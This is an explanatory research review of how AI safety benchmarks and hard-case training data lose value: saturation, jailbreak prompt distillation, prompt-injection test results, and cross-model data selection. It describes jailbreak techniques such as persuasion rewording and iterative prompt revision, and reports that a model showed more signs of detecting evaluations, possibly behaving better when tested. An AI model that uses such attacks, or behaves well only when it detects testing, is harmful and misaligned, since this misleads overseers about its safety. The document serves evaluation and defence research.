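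Their most consistent predictors of saturation were a test's age and size. The share of highly saturated tests was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Age mattered more consistently in a regression that accounted for the other properties. Once the researchers controlled for age, a test's number of citations was no longer significantly associated with saturation.

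The effect of size comes partly from the formula. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of items, to keep a few enormous tests from dominating. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 90%, the index is 0.83 for a test with 100 items, 0.56 for one with 1,000 and 0.16 for one with 10,000. Larger tests do separate models better, but this index would favour them even if their items were no better.

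The square root also affects how many tests count as saturated. With the full 1,000 items in the formula, the index for the same two scores would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for all 60 tests, the order stayed roughly the same, but only 18.3% of the tests remained in the same saturation level, out of five. Their finding that nearly half of tests are saturated is therefore much less certain than their ranking of the tests by saturation.

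The study found no clear benefit from keeping a test private, but only four of the 60 tests were private, so it could have missed a large benefit. OpenAI's connector test adds a little evidence. An internal test is hidden from competitors, but its owner can still measure each version of its models on it and work on whatever fails.

Tests curated by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues list BIG-Bench Hard among the unsaturated tests, though its makers chose tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than the average human rater. Choosing items by old models' failures evidently doesn't necessarily make a test saturate quickly. But the index relies on public leaderboards, which may be out of date, and a leaderboard that mixes old and new models will make a test look less saturated than it is. The study also covered mostly knowledge, reasoning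 and coding tests, so safety tests may age differently.

### Why a hard-case set ages

*Ageing* here means that a data set loses its ability to expose failures or improve models. When a new model does better on old prompts, the most welcome explanation is that it is safer. If so, it should also do better on new prompts of the same kind. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news for this reason, as long as the test was valid.

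The model may instead have trained on the test, or on prompts very like it, and do worse on unfamiliar ones. It may also have learned to recognise tests. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves the rest of the time. Old, widely copied prompts may be the easiest to detect, though the card's finding doesn't establish that.

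Changing the judge can change scores even when the responses stay the same. OpenAI's health test, HealthBench, used to reward long answers, so the company now adjusts scores for length. GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before the adjustment, but Sol led by 57.0 to 56.5 after it. A team should keep its old models' responses as well as the verdicts on them, so that it can run a new judge on those responses and see how much of a score change comes from the judge.

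The causes of a change in score are hard to separate without stored responses. OpenAI reported a score of 93.4% for GPT-5.5 Instant on violent illicit behaviour in May 2026, and 91.3% in August. The difference could come from a newer version of the model, a new grader, a revised policy or chance.

Policy changes alter which response is correct. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter standards to users under 18, so a response that is acceptable for an adult can count as a failure for a teenager. Ideas of harm also change outside companies. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the forms and targets of hate speech shift in ways that a fixed data set can't follow. One of the five test developers interviewed for the paper said that even clinical psychiatrists had trouble agreeing on what counts as harm in conversations about mental health.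 After a policy change, people have to review the old prompts and relabel or remove some of them. Otherwise a model that correctly follows the new policy will seem to have got worse.

New attack methods differ from all these causes because they don't change any model's score on the old prompts. The set still measures what it did before, but attackers now use methods it doesn't cover.

Nobody has clear rules for retiring an old test. Li and colleagues note that software libraries have version numbers and out-of-date notices, but safety tests have nothing similar, and researchers keep citing and reusing old ones. The industry developers Li's team interviewed based their own decisions on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback rather than on published tests.

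Some saturated prompts are still worth keeping as regression tests. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI noticed that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and then adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

### Old attacks and new attackers

A low attack success rate on old prompts is weak evidence that new ones will also fail. On the fine-tuned models that Tan and colleagues tested, for example, a new search found suffixes that worked far more often than the old ones.

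The old prompts are also a biased sample of possible attacks. Attackers found them by searching for weaknesses in earlier models, and developers have had time to train against those weaknesses. Someone who attacks the new model will search for the weaknesses that remain.

OpenAI's prompt injection results depend heavily on the choice of attack. The company considered the connector test saturated by its recent models, but 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions had an estimated success rate of 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts.

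Astra's results show a smaller gap of the same kind. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red in its internal tests, where the share of hidden injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If injections succeed 0.21% of the time on average, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one success in at most about 3% of scenarios, but Gray Swan's estimate for Astra was 8.5%. The two tests cover different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Astra may also be better at resisting the attacker it trained against than other attackers.

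Tests in which the attacker adapts to the target model give better evidence. OpenAI ran such tests on Astra with attackers that had played no part in training. The attackers could probe the model, read its answers and change strategy over several messages. For each number of attempts tested, the model passed only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models.

Even Gray Swan's 8.5% may be lower than what a determined attacker could achieve. Contestants developed the attacks against older models in competitions held no later than April 2026, and OpenAI didn't release Astra until September.

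## Whether prompts chosen with several models make a longer-lasting test

A prompt that broke one model may have done so by luck, or because of a quirk that other models lack. Trying each prompt on several models reduces both risks. In the earlier example, a single run on one model selected 18 of the pool's 900 easy prompts and 50 of its 100 hard ones. Suppose the team instead runs every prompt once on each of four models that share the same 100 hard prompts, and keeps the prompts that break at least three models. It can expect to keep about 31 hard prompts and almost no easy ones.

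A fifth model with the same weaknesses would fail on half of these prompts, compared with 37% of the set chosen with one model. An unrelated model would still fail on them no more often than on the whole pool. Using several models removes the effect of luck on which prompts are chosen, but the test stays hard only for models that share the weaknesses of those used to choose it.

### How Jailbreak Distillation works

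Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, built a test this way. Attacking every new model afresh exposes many failures, but each model then faces different prompts, which makes the scores hard to compare. Their method runs the attacks once, in advance, and saves the prompts that work best:

1. Take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. Run four existing attack methods on four small development models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. The attacks rewrite the requests in ordinary language, for example by adding persuasion or by revising a prompt until it works. The rewritten prompts form the pool.
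3. Try every prompt in the pool on all four development models and count how many it breaks.
4. Keep the 500 prompts with the highest counts, breaking ties at random.

The researchers then ran the 500 prompts on ten other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The average success rate was 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts drawn at random from the same pool and 18.4% for HarmBench requests with no attack added.

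The randomly chosen prompts came from the same requests, attacks and development models as the selected ones, so the extra 28.7 percentage points come from selecting prompts that broke several models. The rise from 18.4% to 53.1% comes from the attacks. The lift from selection is about 1.5 (81.8% divided by 53.1%), and it could have reached at most 1.9 if every selected prompt had always worked. Ranking also raised the success rate of attacks spread over several messages, from 46.0% to 77.5%.

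Some of the 29-point gain from ranking could have come from favouring a strong attack method or easy requests. Prompts from one method, PAP, which rewords requests using persuasion techniques, succeeded 69.9% of the time, so choosing only PAP prompts would have gained about 17 points. However, the final test drew fairly evenly on all four methods. It did leave out 22.5% of the requests, but another selection rule, which took the requests in turn and so covered all of them, still reached 73.3%, a gain of about 20 points.

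The 81.8% figure deserves more caution than the comparison. When Nguyen and colleagues tested PAP on three models, its average success rate was 52.7% under one judging procedure and 6.7% under another. Ranking can make a judge's mistakes worse, because prompts rise to the top of the list when the judge wrongly flags harmless answers to them. Some of Zhang and colleagues' sample prompts ask for a general account of a crime in order to prevent it, and a model could reasonably answer those in part. Their judge for longer conversations agreed with human labels in 98 of 100 cases, but they relied on earlier work for single prompts.

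### The hardened Llama model

The paper reports that every model in its generalisation study, including o1, failed on more than 60% of the prompts. It also reports a success rate of only 7.0% on a version of Llama 3 8B. The appendix shows that these results are consistent because they concern different groups of models. The main experiment used ten models, including this Llama, while the generalisation study dropped it and added four others, for a total of 13. The main experiment's 81.8% average includes the 7.0%, so the other nine models must have averaged about 90%.

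The Llama model's developers had trained it with *circuit breakers*, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content. None of the four development models had this defence. It evidently mattered more than the model family, because another held-out model, a reasoning model built on a Llama of the same size, failed on more than 60% of the prompts.

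The low figure doesn't show that selection was useless against the hardened model, because the paper doesn't report how often randomly chosen prompts broke it. If random prompts worked 2% of the time, the selected ones worked 3.5 times as often. But a team would still get only about 35 failures from 500 selected prompts. One change in how developers train a model can make it rarely fail a test that nine other models fail about 90% of the time.

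### Rebuilding the test

Tests filtered with one model tend to be unfair to that model and its relatives. To check for this bias, Zhang and colleagues removed one family of development models at a time and chose the prompts again. Without the two Llamas, the success rate fell from 93.8% to 93.6% on Llama 3.1 70B and from 7.0% to 5.6% on the hardened Llama. Without Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 90.2% to 88.6% on Gemma 2 27B and from 97.4% to 96.8% on Gemma 3 12B. A biased test would produce drops like these, but so could chance in a test of 500 prompts. A bias is also harder to detect when success rates are above 90%.

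In the generalisation study, ten of the 13 held-out models failed more often than the development models did on average. This is the reverse of ImageNet-A, where the development model scored zero by construction. One reason is that Llama 2 7B, a very cautious model, lowers the development models' average failure rate.

The researchers also rebuilt the test without any of its original 500 prompts. The new version ranked the ten models in nearly the same order, reversing four of the 45 pairs. A team whose test leaked could therefore replace it without changing the rankings much. But the replacement came from the same attacks on the same development models, so a developer that had trained on the leaked version would probably do well on the new one too.

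Renewing the test properly requires new attacks or new development models. In the experiments, adding either one raised the success rate on held-out models. This is evidence for using a variety of models and attacks. But because all these models came from roughly the same period, it doesn't show that a test renewed this way will stay hard as models improve.

### Breaking many models or telling them apart

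If every model fails a test, the test can't rank them. Zhang and colleagues measure *separability* as the share of pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Their "best per goal" rule goes through the requests in turn, each time favouring the prompt that breaks the most development models not yet broken on that request. Their combined rule takes the top prompt for each request and fills the remaining places by overall rank.

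| How the prompts were chosen | Average success rate | Pairs of models told apart | Requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 34 of 45 | 100% |
| At random from the pool | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
| Best per goal | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |
| Combined | 80.3% | 34 of 45 | 100% |
| Ranked by models broken | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |

Ranking produces the most failures but is the worst at separating models. On the ranked test, for example, Gemma 2 27B failed on 90.2% of prompts and Llama 3.1 70B on 93.8%. With 500 prompts, their confidence intervals overlap, running from about 87.6% to 92.8% and from about 91.7% to 95.9%. The best-per-goal rule seems better for comparing models, since it tells six more pairs apart, though its success rate is 8.5 points lower.

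The reason for the trade-off is that a prompt separates models best when some fail and others don't. If a share *p* of models fails on it, the variance of the results is

$$p(1-p),$$

which is 0.25 when half the models fail, 0.09 when 90% do and 0 when all do. Plain requests are too easy for most models and ranked prompts are too hard, while random prompts from this pool happen to be close to the best point. The pattern was less regular for attacks over several messages, where the combined rule came first on both measures.

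The trade-off therefore depends on which models the team tests. If the models fail on only 5% of prompts, harder prompts will expose more failures and separate the models better. A test that is too hard for today's models could also become more useful as later ones improve. But that happens only if they improve gradually, and the hardened Llama skipped the middle range of failure rates, where the test is useful.

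### Two other ways to renew a test

For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) write new prompts and use models' responses to control their difficulty. In the safety part of the test, a language model writes harmful requests based partly on a public database of AI incidents. Three small models, with two to three billion parameters, respond to each request, and the language model uses the results to avoid writing requests that are too easy or too hard. A separate group of open models, some much larger, is then tested on the candidates. The final selection gives the most weight to separability, measured by the *p*(1 − *p*) formula. Of 4,656 candidates, 1,768 entered the test.

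Across 24 models, the gap between the safest and the least safe was 47.7 points, compared with 14.1 on an existing leaderboard. Three separate runs of the whole process ranked the models almost identically. Choosing the prompts by difficulty alone worked nearly as well as the full rule. The formula predicts this because most of these models failed on well under half of the prompts.

Deniz and colleagues also replaced the three small models with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The rankings from the two versions had a correlation of 0.93, which suggests that small, older models can guide the writing of a test for newer ones. However, the same group of open models made the final selection both times, so the experiment doesn't show that the small models could choose the test alone. More directly, the two panels' measures of difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.69 across 1,626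 prompts, so much, but by no means all, of what is hard for small open models is also hard for recent commercial ones.

The scores for individual models are less reliable. The paper reports a safety rate for Gemma 3 27B of 85.5% in one table and 13.5% in another, apparently under the same judge. Its tables also use the labels GPT-5, Claude-4.5 and Gemini 3 for the smaller, cheaper versions named above, so the results are weak evidence about the companies' flagship models.

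*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) updates the subjects of the prompts in AIR-Bench 2024, the set with 314 categories of risk. Software searches 16 sources for new laws and policies, and a language model matches them to existing categories or proposes new ones. The first update added 21 categories, such as theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks. Language models also rewrote all the old prompts, but nobody selected the new prompts by whether models failed on them. This avoids a bias against development models but gives no direct control over difficulty.

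On a scale where 1 means a model always refuses, the average score of 14 models was 0.06 lower on the new English prompts than on the old ones, but the changes varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.90 to 0.91, while Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49. Among the 12 models with scores below 1, Kimi K2 fell from second-safest to seventh. It may have learned to refuse the old public prompts specifically, but the new prompts also differ in style and subject, which could also explain the drop.

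GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets, but only because filters on the companies' services blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores therefore don't measure how the models themselves would respond. Naphade and colleagues acknowledge that the filters may also block harmless requests, which they did not measure.

Deniz and colleagues show that new prompts can separate current models that old tests no longer separate, and Naphade and colleagues show that rewriting old prompts makes some models look much less safe. Neither project has followed a renewed test through several generations of models, so it is unknown how often a team would have to repeat the work.

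### The frontier models of late 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of the *Jailbreak Distillation* prompts on the frontier models of late 2026. The closest evidence is in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which reports new attacks on three Anthropic models using two of the same methods, PAP and TAP. TAP repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's answers. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The table compares these results with those of Zhang and colleagues, who wrote PAP and TAP prompts for their development models and then tried them on ten others.

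| Attack method | Ten models in the 2025 study | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 52.4% | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP | 69.9% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |

The stricter judging can't explain most of the difference. Even before the five judges reviewed the results, an automatic scorer had flagged at most about 16% of attempts in any of these six combinations of model and method. TAP could also adapt to each Claude model, which a stored prompt can't do, so prompts saved from small 2024 models would probably break these three models only rarely.

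This is an inference, not a measurement. The two studies used different requests, and the *Jailbreak Distillation* test contains the strongest prompts from its pool, which could work much better than average ones. Some frontier models, such as Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's test, are far easier to break than others, so many old prompts may still work on them.

A study of open-weight models also suggests that known attacks are becoming less effective. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 264 harmful requests, with and without published types of attack. The attacks raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%. Essentially all of the increase came from the three smaller models, whose rates rose by an average of about 21 percentage points. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses with the attacks than without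 them, possibly because they detected the form of the jailbreak and refused.

Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret, whereas *Jailbreak Distillation* replaces prompts that may have leaked. Secrecy stops developers from training on the exact prompts, but it doesn't help if models learn to resist the whole type of attack.

A team could try to make its test last longer by choosing prompts that break several current frontier models, but such prompts may be scarce. The three Claude models' failures were concentrated in different subjects, such as cybersecurity for Opus 4.8 and psychological manipulation for Fable 5.1. If three models each failed on 5% of 7,826 prompts and their failures were unrelated, only about one prompt would break all three. A test of useful size would need a much larger pool, stronger attacks or some weaker development models. Weaker models would supply plenty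 of prompts, but probably few that break the frontier models.

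## Whether one model can choose training data for another

Developers often use small models to choose training data for large ones, because running a small model over millions of examples takes much less compute. This works only if the examples the small model picks improve the large one. Researchers often measure whether the two models rank examples in a similar order, because that is easier to test. But their rankings can be very similar and still be a bad guide to what either model should train on.

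*Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for example, ranked the 52,000 instructions and answers in the Alpaca collection by *perplexity*, which is high when a model predicts the answer poorly. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and Llama 2 7B, which is over 50 times as large, produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.73. But Llama 2 did far worse when trained on the 5% of examples selected by GPT-2's perplexity than when trained on a random 5%.

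### Hard examples in preference training

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response marked as better. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, studied a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. They measured a model's progress on a pair by the margin

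$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*w the preferred response and *y*l the rejected one. *π* is the probability that the model gives a response, *π*₀ is the same probability before training, and *β* is a constant. A pair's *learned step* is the point in training after which *m* stays above 0.4. A late learned step means the pair is difficult.

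Gao and colleagues measured the order in which four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 pairs left out of training, using ten runs of each model. They report that the order was consistent, but in a caption they claim this only for repeated runs of the same model. The evidence for a common order across models is therefore less clear.

Checking every pair after every training step takes a lot of compute, so they also used a measure that takes less. They trained a model on half the data and calculated its loss, −log *σ*(*m*), on each pair in the other half. They did this with three random splits and averaged the results. For each model, the correlation between this *validation loss* and the learned step was 0.92 or 0.93.

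Training on the pairs with the highest validation loss made models worse. For four models and two data sets, training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs gave better results than training on all of them. Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty made little further difference. The table shows how often an automated judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
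|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| Easiest half | 28.9% | 25.3% |
| All pairs, adjusted for length | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| Easiest half, adjusted for length | 27.1% | 24.9% |

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers, so the adjusted gains of 12.0 and 6.7 points are the safer estimates.

Wrong labels could explain why the hard pairs did harm. The researchers tested this by swapping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. This didn't help, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. The test is weak, because if a quarter of those pairs had wrong labels, swapping all of them would leave three quarters wrong. The harm was also greater in the data set where earlier researchers had found labelling errors.

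Their own explanation is that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. On a data set of about 7,000 pairs, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 did best with the easiest 64%, and the 14-billion version with the easiest 81%. If both versions rank the pairs alike, roughly 1,200 pairs help the larger one and harm the smaller one. So even with a ranking that is right for every model, a developer might not know where to cut it off for a given one. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the researchers found them by fitting a curve to noisy scores. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with the 3-billion model's ranking also helped, but slightly less than using the 7-billion model's own ranking.

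Removing hard data can also remove skills. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral scored 30.4% after training on all the pairs, 28.6% after training on the easiest 60%, and 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the format of the answers and partly to the loss of mathematical examples, many of which were hard. A developer that filtered safety data this way might lose the examples that teach a model to handle difficult attacks.

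### Data that outlives the model that chose it

*Active learning* is an older way to reduce labelling. A model trains on a few labelled examples and picks the unlabelled ones it is least sure about. People label those, and the model trains again. The labelled data often stays in use after a newer model has replaced the one that chose it. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes Burr Settles's 2009 warning that such data may be less useful to a different kind of model.

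Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether one model can choose training data for another, using three kinds of text classifier on four data sets. Classifiers trained on data they had chosen themselves beat those trained on the same amount of random data in 60.9% of comparisons. Classifiers trained on data that a different classifier had chosen did so in only 37.5%. On one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, an LSTM (a type of neural network) scored 87.6% when trained on its own choices, 86.7% on random data and 85.8% on a convolutional network's choices.

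Some of these failures came from poor data selection and had little to do with a mismatch between models. On customer reviews, the convolutional network scored 74.1% with random data but only 65.2% with data that a committee of LSTMs had selected. The selected data was also worse than random data for the LSTM itself (65.4% against 68.0%).

Results were better when the task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. Lowell and colleagues found that data chosen by either of two models almost always beat random data for training the other. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) reports that chosen data generally transfers reasonably well between transformers, the family of networks behind today's language models. Transfer tended to work better when the two models chose data in a similar order, so agreement between models matters, though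 it isn't enough on its own.

### Small models that choose for large ones

Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *Selection via Proxy*, found that a small network can often select training data for a large network about as well as the large network itself can. They spent about half an hour training a small image classifier on the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, and counted how often it misclassified each picture after previously getting it right. They then trained a much deeper network on the half of the pictures with the highest counts, and its error was not significantly higher than when it trained on all of them. Networks of different depths ranked the pictures about as similarly as repeated runs of one network did.

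The model that chooses the data doesn't need the same design as the model trained on it. Coleman and colleagues used fastText, a simple text classifier that trained in under ten minutes, to choose Amazon reviews for a deep network that took almost 17 hours to train on the full set. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With large labelling budgets, the deep network's error was up to 14% lower than with random reviews. When the task was to predict the exact star rating, neither fastText's choices nor the deep network's own beat random data. A small model can therefore choose data for a large one, but this is only worth doing if the large model's own choices would have helped.

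Li and colleagues got much better results when they replaced perplexity with a score called *instruction-following difficulty*:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{perplexity of the answer, given the instruction}}{\text{perplexity of the answer alone}}$$

A score near 1 means the instruction barely helps the model predict the answer. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on the 5% of Alpaca examples with the highest scores below 1, using several models to calculate the scores. The last column of the table compares each result with training on all 52,000 examples. A value of 0 means the model lost every comparison, 1 means the two did equally well, and 2 means it won every comparison.

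| Model that chose the examples | Rank correlation with Llama 2 7B | Share of Llama 2's choices it also made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0 | about 5% | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 28% | 1.133 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.68 | 26% | 1.165 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.69 | 27% | 1.064 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.80 | 38% | 1.096 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 100% | 1.303 |

All the small models chose better than chance, but Llama 2 chose best for itself. Llama 2 took 161 minutes to score the data, and GPT-2 took 8. GPT-Neo agreed with Llama 2 most but came third of the four small models, so closer agreement brought no clear benefit. Those gaps may be due to chance, because the test had only 218 instructions.

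*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) measures usefulness more directly. It uses data attribution, which estimates how training on an example changes a model's output, and reports that data affects small and large models in consistent ways.

### Why these results are compatible

Lowell and colleagues found little benefit from transferred data partly because even the data a classifier chose for itself beat random data only three times in five. Their data sets were also small. On customer reviews, each classifier made its first choices after training on about 75 reviews, while the models Coleman and colleagues used began with about 1,000 images or 72,000 Amazon reviews. A barely trained classifier's uncertainty about an example probably depends more on chance details of its training than on the example itself.

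Whether one model can choose data for another also depends on how much of the data is kept. The two models' rankings need to agree only roughly to drop the less useful half of a data set, but much more closely to pick the best 5%. GPT-2 and Llama 2 shared 28% of their top 5% and 49% of their top 15%, although larger groups would overlap more even by chance.

"Hard" also means different things in these studies. Li and colleagues improved their models by keeping the hardest 5% of examples, while Gao and colleagues improved theirs by removing the hardest half. A high IFD score, Li's measure, means the instruction does not yet help the model predict the answer, so the model may learn something from imitating the answer. A high validation loss, Gao's measure, means a model still gets a pair wrong after training on similar ones. The pair may be too difficult for the model, or the label may be wrong.

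### Prompts that a model gets right some of the time

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task repeatedly, and training makes its successful responses more likely. Many developers use this on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems, and give each response a reward of 1 or 0. They often keep only the prompts that the current model solves some of the time.

The reason is easiest to see in a widely used method called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the method scores response *i* by comparing its reward *r* with the rest of the group:

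$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation of } r}$$

Training makes responses with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If all the responses succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the prompt about which responses are better. If each response succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1. The same formula is used to measure how well a prompt separates models.

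The table follows one prompt through training, with 16 responses each time.

| Stage of training | *p* | Variance | Chance that all 16 rewards are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.09 | 19% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.003% |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 44% |

The prompt is most useful in the middle of training and loses most of its value by the end, although its text hasn't changed. A second model that succeeds 95% of the time from the start would learn little from it. For a safety prompt, where success means a safe response, *p* is 1 minus the hardness *h*.

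Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) offer a more general argument in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They compare the current model with the best one that training could reach for a given penalty on change, *β*, and state that the two differ by at least *p*(1 − *p*)/2*β*². This is only an approximation. When *β* = 1 and *p* = 0.95, their own formula gives a difference of 0.018, which is less than the stated minimum of 0.024. The argument from GRPO doesn't depend on this result.

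### Fixed and updated difficulty scores

Because *p* changes during training, a difficulty score calculated beforehand goes out of date, much as fixed hard negatives do. Bae and colleagues measured the effect of this by training Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics problems. In each filtered run, they kept problems with a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8, but varied how they obtained the rates.

| Source of the success rates | Average score on five mathematics tests |
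|---|---|
| No filter | 26.3% |
| The starting model, scored once | 26.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, scored once | 28.4% |
| The current model, updated throughout | 29.8% |

Updated scores worked best, but fixed scores from the larger Qwen model worked better than fixed scores from the starting 3B model. The problems were easier for the larger model than for the 3B model before training, but harder than for the 3B model after training. The larger model's scores may therefore have better suited the middle of training. If so, fixed scores from a somewhat stronger model could be a better guide than fixed scores from the model being trained.

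Small gaps in this experiment may be due to chance. About half of the 1.4-point advantage of updated scores over the larger model's comes from one question on one test. Removing only the problems the model never solved gave 24.9%, worse than no filter, even though such problems should teach almost nothing. The overall benefit of updating is more convincing. All five filters that removed both the easiest and the hardest problems beat no filter, with scores from 27.3% to 30.1%, and the best of them also raised a 7B model's score from 39.6% to 41.8%. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) likewise says that filtering during training added substantially to the benefits of a one-off filter beforehand.

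Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *DARE* that existing difficulty estimates became less accurate after about 40 training steps. Most kinds of filtering made a small mathematics model learn faster, but its final accuracy rose only from 67.4% with random problems to between 67.9% and 69.8%. The test had only 500 questions, so even the largest gain could be chance. Having the model judge difficulty itself was one of the least accurate ways to estimate it, yet this reached the same 69.8% as the updated estimates Zhou and colleagues designed. Updating the estimates may therefore save computing time more than it improves the finished model.

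### What researchers have tested on safety data

These results all come from images, reviews, general instructions and mathematics, not safety training, so applying them to hard safety cases is an inference.

The most direct safety evidence comes from a study of which training data to leave out. Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals, and Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, tried to find the examples responsible. They recorded how three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, represent harmful requests followed by safe or unsafe responses. They scored every training example by how much more its representation resembled those with unsafe responses than those with safe ones, averaged the scores across the three models, and removed the highest-scoring examples. They then fine-tuned four other models on the rest. The table shows how often these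 four models complied with harmful requests after training on Alpaca.

| Fine-tuned model | No filter | Random removal | Best rival method | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 62.0% | 59.1% | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.1% | 29.5% | 17.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.1% | 41.8% | 21.6% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 22.1% | 12.5% | 8.8% |

Models can evidently identify data that would make an unrelated model less safe. Wu and colleagues report that their method, which scores data with three outside models, outperformed other methods even when those used the model being trained to do the scoring. But the other methods also calculated risk differently, so the comparison doesn't show that outside models choose better than the model itself. Finding examples that damage safety is also a different task from finding prompts that teach it.

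Other work shows that selecting examples can make safety training much more efficient, but it doesn't test whether examples selected by one model also work for another. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that about 700 examples, chosen from a set of 40,000, protected models about as well as 5,616 examples picked by a language-model judge or 21,566 picked by keywords.

Safety researchers also disagree about which failures to keep. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that draws 64 responses to each jailbreak and keeps only the prompts that get both safe and unsafe responses. The method needs at least one safe response because it trains the model on its own safe answers. *DataRx* (2026) describes a data set called UnsafeChain, whose makers chose prompts that consistently produced unsafe responses and corrected the answers. Prompts that a model always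 fails are useless for GRPO, but they can still be useful if the right answer comes from another source.

Filtering by success rate is also harder when no program can check the answer, because a judge's mistakes add up over repeated responses. With 64 responses per prompt, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, would make nearly half of the prompts the model always handles safely look like ones it sometimes fails. Requiring at least three flagged responses would cut that share to about 3%.

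## Whether training on one model's failures protects another

A team that trains its new model on last year's thousand prompts, which broke a different model, wants the new model to resist attacks that nobody has written yet, as well as those prompts. A convincing test of such training therefore needs both new attacks and a model other than the one the training prompts broke. Studies of jailbreaks rarely have both, but some older experiments on reading comprehension do.

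### Questions written to beat a weaker model

For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues paid people to write questions about short passages until a model got one wrong. They did this with BiDAF, an older and weaker network, then BERT, then the stronger RoBERTa. From the questions each model got wrong, they took 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They then trained new copies of all three models on each training set. The table shows RoBERTa's scores, from 0 to 100, based on how many words its answers shared with the correct ones.

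| RoBERTa's training questions | Ordinary questions | Questions that beat BiDAF | Questions that beat BERT | Questions that beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Beat BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

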